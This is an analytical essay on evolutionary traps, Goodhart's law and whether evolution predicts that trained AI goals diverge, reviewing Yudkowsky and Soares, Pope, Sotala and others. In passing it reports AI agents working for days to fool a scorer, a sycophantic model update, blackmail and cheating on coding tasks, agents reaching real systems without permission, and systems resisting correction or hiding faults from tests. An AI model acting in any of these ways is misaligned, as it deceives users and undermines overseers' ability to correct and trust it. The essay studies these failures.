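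Both predictions follow from the threshold formula for predators, with food or water in place of danger. An animal will respond to a good imitation when the cue it copies is reliable, because a reliable cue is strong evidence that the food or water is present. It will also respond when missing the food or water would be disastrous, because that lowers the threshold for responding.

According to Zimmer, the three biologists surveyed 445 studies of traps and found that 86 percent of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. This is a weak test of the framework because severe traps are defined as ones that animals prefer, which guarantees some extra attraction, and because a survey of traps leaves out the imitations that animals ignored.

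A new signal doesn't always have to resemble an old one to trigger a trap. *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* argues that entirely new signals can do so through hidden preferences. In an example from *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017), female zebra finches prefer males to which researchers have attached a white feather crest, but not a crest of any other color. The females may be responding to a cue from a different task, since they like to line their nests with white feathers.

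*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends the framework to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something new. The framework then also covers the opposite mistake of passing up something good, as when prey hide from tourists and go hungry.

To use any version of the framework, a biologist has to know which things seem alike to the animal. Dry asphalt doesn't look like water to a person, so nobody would have listed it as a likely trap before learning that mayflies see polarization. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, judged that biologists still understood these sensory and cognitive mechanisms poorly.

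### Four types of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In their basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts only options whose M is above a cutoff.

In *regressional* Goodhart, M equals G plus random noise. Options with a high M tend to have high noise as well as a high G, so on average their G is lower than M suggests. The earlier calculation of how much of a food's appeal comes from nourishment is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, because one can estimate the noise and allow for it.

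In *extremal* Goodhart, choosing a high value of the proxy M leads to conditions where its relationship to the goal G is different from usual. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Open-ended responses make this type more likely, as when water insects choose surfaces more polarized than any pond. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional type because the relationship can change sharply.

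*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone breaks the connection between a proxy and its goal by acting on the proxy or on a step between them. For example, a teacher who alters grades does not improve anyone's learning. Contraception is close to this type, since couples act on the step between sex and birth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a reward model that favors long answers as a possible case, because making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

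*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals, such as a cuckoo. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect this to affect their results because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working for days on ways to fool a scorer.

Pressure on the proxy can produce any of the four Goodhart types, but some mismatches involve no such pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one that optimization causes. Grebes fail at fish ponds because farmers stock large fish, and jumpy prey waste time because predators have become rare. Neither change came from anyone pursuing a proxy. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes two of the types, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

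How much harm the pressure does depends on how large the rare errors in the proxy can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the model

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If ξ has a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If its extreme values are common enough, compared with those of G, then among the options with the highest M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

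An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose G and ξ both have normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that ξ is between 10 and 100 for one option in a thousand. Choosing the option with the highest M out of 10 gives an average G of about 1.1. Choosing from 100 gives 1.6, but choosing from 1,000 gives only 0.8, and choosing from 10,000 gives almost nothing, because the chosen option nearly always has one of the extreme errors. Without those errors, choosing from 10,000 would give 2.7. Mild pressure on a proxy can therefore help while strong pressure ruins the result, even when extreme errors are rare.

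### The chance of a mistake and its harm

A proxy can go wrong often and do little damage, or go wrong rarely and kill. The average loss from a type of mistake is roughly

e × s × c,

where e is how often the individual meets the misleading thing, s the chance that it makes the mistake at each meeting and c the harm each mistake does. Suppose an animal meets tourists 100 times a year, hides from them 90 percent of the time and loses 0.0005 young each time it hides. It loses 0.045 young a year. Another animal meets one toad a year, attacks it half the time and, if it does, dies and loses the two young it would have had. It loses one young on average, though it makes far fewer mistakes. The number of cues and the shape of the response mainly affect s, while corrective feedback can lower s after the first mistake if c is not too large.

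Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, studied the same three quantities in a computer model and added a fourth, the vulnerability of the species. They simulated animals spread over 3 to 50 patches of habitat that differed in size, quality and position. Then they turned between a tenth and all of the patches into traps by lowering survival or breeding there and making the patches up to ten times as attractive. For each landscape they compared the population's growth rate λ with and without traps:

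impact = (λ with traps − λ without) / λ without.

One simulation study of ecological traps ran 3,000 combinations of settings and kept the 2,688 that contained traps and in which the population would not have shrunk without them. In the median case, traps lowered the growth rate by 45 percent. The share of patches that were traps strongly affected both growth and how long the population was likely to last. The traps' attractiveness affected growth but had no clear effect on how long the population lasted. Traps that killed animals slowed growth more than traps that reduced breeding.

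Some results were less intuitive. Animals that traveled farther suffered more, perhaps because they met more traps. Species that normally survived and bred well lost more population growth because they had more to lose, though Hale and colleagues expect slow breeders to die out locally more often. In rare cases, traps helped, because an attractive patch that did little harm could serve as a stepping stone between good patches. Choosing settings to favor this effect made a benefit 19 times as likely.

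Hale and colleagues also varied how far away the animals could perceive a patch, but this made little difference to the harm from traps. They set the traps' added attractiveness directly, so the model can show how much a given attraction matters but not which cues produce it. They suggest that animals using several cues may be less susceptible, because several cues would have to be misleading at once, but they did not test this.

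### Traps that people build on purpose

Pest controllers try to make animals fail, so their successes and mistakes are evidence about what makes a trap work. Robertson and colleagues describe three ways to build one: make a bad option more attractive, make an attractive option worse without changing how it seems to the animal, or do both.

The best-documented success is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters on the ground removed 84 percent and hunters in helicopters another 15 percent. The remaining 1 percent, about 2,300 goats, were hard to remove, and earlier eradication efforts had failed at this stage. Managers fitted captured females, known as "Judas goats", with radio collars, released them, and followed them to the wild goats they joined. Later they sterilized some of these females and used hormones to keep them in heat, which drew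 out wary males.

The decoys therefore accounted for only about one goat in a hundred, but without them the population could have recovered. They also support the design principle of using the strongest attraction when targets are scarce and hidden. However, there was no comparison island with only ordinary Judas goats, so it is uncertain how much the hormones themselves contributed.

An attractive trap doesn't work if the animals never encounter it. On Guam, managers killed invasive brown tree snakes with poisoned mice on the ground, then began dropping the bait from helicopters to reach snakes in the treetops. Robertson and colleagues also report that control efforts at the hubs from which an invader spreads can reduce its range by up to 40 percent. Both results fit Hale and colleagues' model, in which encounters are important.

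African farmers can protect maize from stem-boring moths by surrounding it with plants that lure the moths away. To choose these plants, researchers isolated the chemicals that attract the moths, then looked for species that emit many of them but on which the larvae develop poorly. Here, using several cues made the trap more attractive. Exaggerating a cue can also work. Cane toad tadpoles eat toad eggs when they detect the toads' poison, and adding unnaturally high concentrations of the poison to ponds makes the tadpoles eat as many eggs as they can.

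Robertson and colleagues also pooled results from 27 papers on traps that people created by accident. On average, the traps reduced survival or reproduction by 1.3 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7). Traps that arose because a poor option had become more attractive did significantly more harm than the other kinds.

The paper's conclusion that stronger preferences lead to worse outcomes is worded more strongly than its evidence supports. Severe traps did more harm on average than equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference may also reflect which traps biologists happened to study, since a mayfly's eggs die on asphalt however strongly the asphalt attracted her. The analysis also includes only demonstrated traps, so it doesn't measure how often an exaggerated cue does no harm.

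Robertson and colleagues recommend keeping pests from escaping evolutionary traps by alternating cues and exploiting behavior that varies little genetically. The spider mites that kept their preference for cucumber through ten generations of selection fit the second recommendation. In the wild, red-legged frogs escaped by evolving avoidance of introduced bullfrogs, which took about 70 years. A North American butterfly still prefers to lay eggs on invasive garlic mustard, but selection repaired the link between proxy and objective by making its caterpillars do better on the plant where it is common.

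### Predictions made in advance

Predictions made before a failure are better evidence than explanations made afterward, because almost any case has some feature that could account for the failure. Such predictions are uncommon. Carthey and Blumstein (2018) noted that earlier hypotheses were too specific to predict how prey would respond when predators arrived or disappeared, and proposed using the prey's evolutionary experience instead. If experience with similar predators helps, prey should respond more strongly to introduced predators that resemble native ones. Wallach and colleagues later found no such difference in small mammals, though only in populations that had survived the introduced predators.

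A prediction about reef fish has somewhat better support. Simulations had suggested that populations could go extinct if animals chose habitat by following others of their kind into traps. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, when adults are there. This confirms the behavior but not the extinction, and the paper presents the finding as an unexpected benefit of fieldwork, not as a planned test.

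Conservationists have also predicted how animals will respond to a changed cue. White grids on solar panels made the panels less attractive to insects, as we would expect if polarized light attracts them. Predictions about learning have a worse record, since quoll populations fell further where managers had scattered training baits than where they had not.

The most precise predictions concern small trained agents. Brown and Young used an agent's training history to predict which object it would favor, and they were usually right. No one can yet make such predictions for an animal in a new environment, partly because no one has a complete record of what its ancestors encountered.

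### Scoring seven human drives

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight tried to judge evolution's overall success in humans by scoring how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals from a 2010 psychological model. The scores range from 0, for complete disregard, to 10, for as strongly as in the evolutionary past.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
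| Self-protection | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

Dynomight finds the average of 8.2 remarkably high but admits that the numbers are made up. Someone else could easily give parenting a 4 because of low birth rates, or friendship an 8 because people message their friends all day. There is no measurement of the past to compare with, and dynomight is unsure how modern marriages compare with those in tribal bands.

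The choice of goals is a bigger problem. The psychologists built their list by thinking about how the motives of living people relate to reproduction. A drive that had faded since the Stone Age would probably not appear on it, so the average is likely to be too high. The average also depends on how one divides up motives. For example, adding an eighth goal with a score of 1 would lower it to 7.3.

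Dynomight tries to avoid choosing targets after the fact by including only goals that were closely tied to reproduction in the past. Dynomight also argues that success at a goal is evidence about evolution, whereas failure may only mean the goal was unimportant. This is reasonable for a single goal, but if only failures can be explained away, an average of successes and failures is hard to interpret.

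The scores also measure only whether people still pursue a goal. Status gets a 10 because people still want it, although it no longer reliably brings more children. Dynomight acknowledges this problem and concludes that dividing reproduction into smaller goals failed, since almost nobody cares about donating sperm or eggs. Culture also makes the scores harder to interpret, because many parents teach their children to want families, and dynomight thinks birth rates would be lower if they didn't. The exercise is a fair reminder that many old drives remain strong, but it can't show which features kept them strong because it doesn't score features.

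### Ranking the features by evidence

The evidence that a feature separates failures from successes is strongest where researchers changed only that feature, measured the effect on the objective, and found that effect in more than one kind of system.

By this standard, training variety ranks highest. When Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. changed how often training levels separated the proxy from the goal, the agents changed what they pursued. Anthropic's additional restraint tasks had a similar effect on a language model. The evidence from animals is weaker, because the woylies that had lived with a small predator had no comparison group from a reserve without one. The variety also has to be the right kind. Brown and Young's agents pursued more kinds of objects after training on more features, and many cuckoo hosts still accept cuckoo chicks despite a long history with cuckoos.

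The next feature is pressure on the proxy. When Gao and colleagues increased this pressure step by step, true quality, as measured by a second model, rose and then fell. Cuckoos and pest controllers provide independent examples. Food is a less certain example, because people in Hall and colleagues' trial overate processed meals that they did not find more pleasant. Proxies can also fail without this pressure, as when mayflies are attracted to roads even though nobody designed the roads to attract them.

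There is good experimental evidence that corrective feedback helps, but its effect depends on what the signal tracks. Using nausea to train quolls to avoid toads helped them survive in the short term, and animals stopped associating water in the mouth with relief when the water never reached the blood. Gannets learned just as readily to feed at fishing boats, but this harmed their chicks.

The best evidence for open-ended responses comes from the experiment with five shades of tray, where catches in all seven fly families rose overall with polarization. That experiment, like most of the other evidence, measured attraction, not survival or breeding. A trap can also work without an exaggerated cue, as it does for grebes, which are attracted by real fish.

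The evidence that the harm from each type of mistake matters is mostly theoretical. The threshold formula explains why animals lean toward the less harmful mistake, and Hale and colleagues' simulations show how much this harm affects a population. But the harm is a better guide to how damaging a failure will be than to whether one will occur, and it can change with the environment.

How easily a proxy can diverge from the objective must matter, because this kind of failure requires the two to diverge. But it is a weak predictor of failure until someone finds a way to judge it beforehand.

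The evidence on whether using more cues prevents failures is contradictory. Male jewel beetles used at least three cues and still mounted brown bottles, but Robertson and colleagues report that green bottles did not attract them, so requiring the right color did prevent some mistakes. Yet pest controllers add cues to make their traps more attractive. The outcome probably depends on whether a single object is likely to match all the cues at once.

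The difference between a sensory target and a learned concept has the least support as a way to separate failures from successes. Status is the only well-developed example of a concept that carried over to new settings, and researchers disagree about whether it is a single concept. A reader of dynomight's post suggests that people accept sweets without calories but would be horrified by a fake child, which fits the idea that the target of some drives is more than a sensation. No one has tested that intuition. OpenAI's agents worked for days to satisfy a scorer that did not exist, which shows that a learned target can also mislead.

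## How far evidence from evolution applies to trained networks

Much of the evidence on what makes proxy goals fail comes from animals. To use it to predict what AI systems will do, we need a reason to think that training works enough like natural selection. The best-known argument from one to the other goes as follows:

1. Natural selection optimized organisms for reproduction.
2. It produced organisms that pursue proxies for reproduction.
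3. The proxies came apart from reproduction when conditions changed.
4. Training resembles selection in the respects that caused this.
5. Therefore, the goals of trained AI systems will come apart from what their developers trained them for in similar ways.

### Squirrels and chatbots

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of this argument. Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why animals ended up with proxy goals. An animal can't foresee that eating fatty food now will help its young survive the winter, so genes build a brain that finds fat rewarding. The reward is closely linked to what the animal does but only distantly to reproduction.

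Yudkowsky and Soares extended the argument to AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. They use "growing" to mean *gradient descent*, the usual training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that improves its score. Engineers can train a network this way without understanding the network that results.

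The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares this with the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, and selection could produce an instinct to hide nuts much more easily than a brain that understands winter, food and mating and plans accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent likewise tends to strengthen whatever improves behavior soonest, and that chatbots flatter users because training gave them a similar impulse. Such instincts can be crude. The supplement mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes where they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that engineers had made silent.

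One argument that trained networks may learn proxy goals doesn't depend on evolution. Even if training produced only systems that plan, the training data would not distinguish a system that is helpful from one that gets people to say it is helpful. The coin agent's training levels were ambiguous in the same way.

Their conclusion is much stronger than the claim that trained goals can diverge. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this step from evolution to AI "barely justified".

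### Did selection optimize for reproduction?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not itself what selection favors. He imagines breeding moths for a light color. His 100 moths carry 120 copies of a gene version for light color and 80 copies of a version for dark. He lets all the lightest moths breed, along with some of the others. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is then

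light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

The breeder was selecting for light moths, and these figures measure only how strongly his choices favored them. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating moths, and the color they select for can change. Dark moths survived better in sooty English cities, and light moths did better again once the air was cleaner.

On this view, selection favored many motives, including desire for sex and care for children, rather than a single objective that people later abandoned. Most people still have those motives. Sotala also points out that parents could limit their families long before modern contraception, by killing or neglecting infants, so sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children. He thinks an AI might keep its goals more reliably than humans have, because developers can train it on one constant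 criterion, but he warns against drawing strong conclusions from the analogy.

One reader replied that the argument about AI requires only that drives stay the same while their consequences change, not that selection had a single objective. Sotala accepted this weaker version, but he objects to the claim that the evolutionary record shows that AI will deviate catastrophically by default.

His objection also doesn't affect the loss L from the first section, because L requires only a score. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road has no surviving offspring, and we can count that without deciding what selection was "for". The objection is stronger against conclusions drawn from human behavior. If selection favored a mixture of motives, a person who puts a career ahead of a third child may be weighing those motives much as people always have.

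### Does a large population count as success?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that selection has an objective, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes. He argues that humans are very successful by that measure, scoring above 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. He adds that if intelligence often led brains to stop serving reproduction, archaeologists might have found the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing. They have found no such ruins, but they also haven't found another species that became as intelligent as humans and flourished, so the record amounts to one trial.

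A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that animals without gene A multiply each generation by

1.1 − 0.2f,

where f is the share of animals that carry A, and that carriers multiply by 5 percent more than this. Carriers always do better than the others, so A spreads until every animal has it. The population then multiplies by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 each generation and shrinks toward extinction.

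Cannell answered that competition between groups tends to eliminate such genes, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. His critics responded that selection between groups is weak compared with selection within them. They also accused him of picking an extreme outcome of a search and then claiming it had been the goal.

Cannell compares humans with other apes, while L, on the other side of the debate, compares what people do with what they could do instead, such as donating sperm.

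To test whether people care about their genes at all, Soares asks in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* whether parents would protest if their children were going to "transition to silicon" and no longer have genomes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) answers this kind of question by arguing that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. If selection favored the molecule itself, animals' cells would be full of spare copies of DNA, which would take few resources to make. By that standard, children made of silicon might count as descendants if they kept their parents' traits. But Soares also asks whether you would agree to die and be replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Most people would surely refuse, and their answer doesn't depend on what a gene is made of.

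### Evolution or growing up?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the argument from evolution compares training with the wrong process. Selection affects what a brain learns only indirectly, by adjusting the genes that set up its reward circuitry and its way of learning. The brain then learns from whatever it encounters. Someone who loves ice cream today has a brain that learned from the start in a world with ice cream, not one that was trained on the savanna and then moved to a city. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs and considers learning within a lifetime a closer comparison for AI training. A participant in the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution* similarly says that genes set the reward functions and culture supplies most of the data.

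The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is Soares's term for a sudden jump in which an AI's abilities extend to many new areas but its good behavior does not. Human history looks like a precedent, because technology advanced much faster than genes could adapt. Pope attributes the human jump to a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Nearly everything a brain learned was lost at death until culture began to preserve some of it. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't discard nearly everything a network learns after each small adjustment, so he sees no similar store of lost learning that AI could start to preserve.

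Pope's objection applies less to animals whose responses are mostly inborn. A mayfly's attraction to polarized light is in place before she encounters a road. When she reaches one, she acts on a response that selection shaped in a different environment. She is therefore a closer analogue than any human to a network whose parameters no longer change.

Lifetime learning produces its own proxies, as in gannets that learn to follow fishing boats, but it can also pass on values reliably. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give the example of a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to think so too, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". (The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work endangers the world.) But their example concerns a familiar case,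 and it leaves open how the same person would judge a new kind of contract that has the effect of interest but a different form.

Steven Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor analogy for future AI, but he remains worried. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) gives particular attention to systems that learn autonomously. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his version of the analogy, which replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that developers can hope to do better than Ev. An AI robustly motivated to be obedient could apply that motive in many new situations, as optimists expect, but Byrnes asks whether obedience would really be its motive.

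His disagreement with Pope is therefore partly about what future AI will be like. Ev's absence matters little if developers keep choosing the data and rewards for everything a system learns, but it matters a great deal if the system mostly teaches itself. People can also reject the analogy without being optimistic about AI. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Byrnes agrees with about 90 percent of the book but disputes some of its reasoning.

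### Differences that change the predictions

**The genome is too small to specify each brain connection.** The human genome has about three billion letters, and the brain has roughly 86 trillion connections, so each letter would have to set nearly 30,000 of them. Genes can link a sweet taste to a reward, but *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could make every adult want a highly abstract goal regardless of how they grew up. Some possible brains do want such goals, so evolution's failure to produce them reliably is weak evidence about methods that adjust the network itself, as gradient descent does. Adjusting the network directly makes divergence less likely and weakens the prediction that learned goals will stay close to the senses. But access to every parameter is not enough, since the coin agent's developers had it and still could not tell from the parameters which goal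 the agent would pursue.

**Gradient updates act on behavior.** In REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, taking action a in situation s changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = k × R × ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here k is the learning rate, R is the reward that followed, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but training can reinforce only actions the system has tried. A commenter on Sotala's post infers that a system's past actions are a better guide to its later behavior than the reward is. For example, the agent that went to the corner after the cheese had moved was doing what training had reinforced.

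Such frequent, targeted updates make divergence less likely in situations that training covers. They also weaken the prediction that fatal mistakes go uncorrected, because a network can lose a game a million times and learn from every loss, while a quoll that dies from eating a toad learns nothing. The prediction about training variety still applies, because situations that never arise in training produce no updates.

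*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to breeding, where people decide what to favor. Like breeders, developers choose a target, but breeders must wait for useful variation to appear by chance. The spider mites that kept preferring cucumber probably lacked that variation. Gradient descent can calculate a useful change without waiting for one to appear.

**Designers can anticipate new conditions.** Mayflies encountered asphalt only after roads were built, but AI developers can invent unfamiliar situations, test a system in them and add them to its training. This makes a proxy goal less likely to diverge from the intended one. It also makes forecasts based on a lack of variety in past training less reliable, because developers can add the missing variety. They still have to think of the right tests, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released an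 update that made its model flatter users.

**Language models first learn human concepts.** A language model has some understanding of kindness before anyone rewards it for being kind. Selection could not link rewards to the concept of genetic fitness in our ancestors, because they had no such concept. A model is therefore less likely to learn a crude substitute for the intended goal, which weakens the prediction that trained systems will rely on one or two simple cues.

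But having the concept of a goal may not be enough to make a system pursue it. One commenter notes that people have always understood what grandchildren are. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a much better proxy for fitness than wanting sweet food, but selection did not make it our dominant motive. Human text also contains concepts that can make divergence more likely, such as how a malicious assistant behaves or what an examiner looks for. Training on insecure code seems to have drawn on the concept of a malicious assistant.

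Barnett and colleagues argue that the failures Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, show human drives rather than alien ones. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI motives will be strange, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a very powerful system with ordinary human selfishness could also be dangerous.

**Developers can retrain or withdraw a system after release.** OpenAI began withdrawing that update within days, while red-legged frogs took decades to evolve avoidance of bullfrogs. Retraining makes lasting divergence less likely, though it doesn't prevent the initial divergence. This weakens the prediction that a proxy will keep failing if the system itself gets no corrective feedback, because people can supply that feedback.

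Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist correction. After that, they argue, alignment has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI will be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not easily take over the world. They wrote this in November 2025, before the security-test incidents of July 2026. Those incidents occurred in this middle period, since the agents reached real systems without permission but OpenAI could still withdraw the main model involved in its incident.

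Retraining can also hide a fault. Suppose 10 of 100 model versions have a harmful proxy goal and tests reveal it in half of those 10. If developers discard every version that fails, 5 of the remaining 95 still have a harmful goal, and repeating the same tests will not reveal it. Repeated correction then selects for passing the tests, which is another proxy.

### Three uses of the evidence

Evidence from evolution can be used to prove that divergence is possible, to estimate how often it occurs, or to generate hypotheses about its causes. The objections affect these uses very differently.

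Nearly all of these objections leave the proof of possibility intact. Sotala accepts it, as does *The Evolution Argument Sucks*. Cannell's population figures are consistent with it, since a successful species can still have drives that fail. Pope's objection weakens it for humans, whose brains learn afresh in each generation, but not for mayflies. Experiments such as the one with the coin agent have since shown the same thing directly. The human case may still persuade someone who thinks a system trained on a reward must end up wanting it. Such a person could dismiss the coin agent as too simple to understand its reward, but that is harder to say about people who understand evolution.

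Evolution is a poor basis for estimating how often trained goals will diverge. The human record looks like a success if one counts people and a failure if one counts missed opportunities to reproduce, and animal studies concentrate on species already in trouble. Every difference between selection and training also makes the estimate less reliable. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the problem to estimating casualties in a war. Past wars may help with estimates for a war that hasn't started, but relying on them would be absurd for a current war that has its own casualty estimates.

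A small calculation shows how quickly direct evidence can take over. Suppose the evolutionary cases suggest that 90 percent of proxy goals will fail, and we give them the weight of two direct tests. If 5 of 100 tests on AI systems then show a failure, the combined estimate is

(0.9 × 2 + 5) / (2 + 100) ≈ 6.7 percent.

Starting from 10 percent instead of 90 would give 5.1 percent, so the starting point hardly matters.

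Tests of trained networks are informative only if they resemble the conditions of interest. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they do, because a chatbot trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could explain away any good behavior, and that a colleague's gift of homemade cookies, for example, might be part of a plot to poison the office. They consider the theory untestable. A reader of their essay objected that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are much more capable, so a lack of examples today proves little. That is a reason to be uncertain about future systems, but it doesn't make evolution a better basis for an estimate, because squirrels and mayflies differ from a far more powerful AI even more than today's language models do.

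The objections matter least when researchers use evolution as a source of hypotheses, because they can test each hypothesis on trained systems and drop it if it fails. Pope would reject even this use for forecasting the pace of AI progress. In a comment on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also objects to attempts to "rescue" human evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. Another skeptic asks whether natural selection has ever helped anyone predict how a particular training algorithm behaves.

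Brown and Young's model of their maze agents resembles an account of learning within one animal's lifetime, and nothing in it came from natural selection. This supports Pope's view that lifetime learning is the closer comparison, at least while a network is training. Once training stops and the parameters are fixed, inborn responses such as the mayfly's become more relevant. For a system that keeps learning after release, gannets and quolls are better sources of hypotheses than mayflies, because what gannets and quolls learn depends on which consequences of their actions they experience and whether they survive them.
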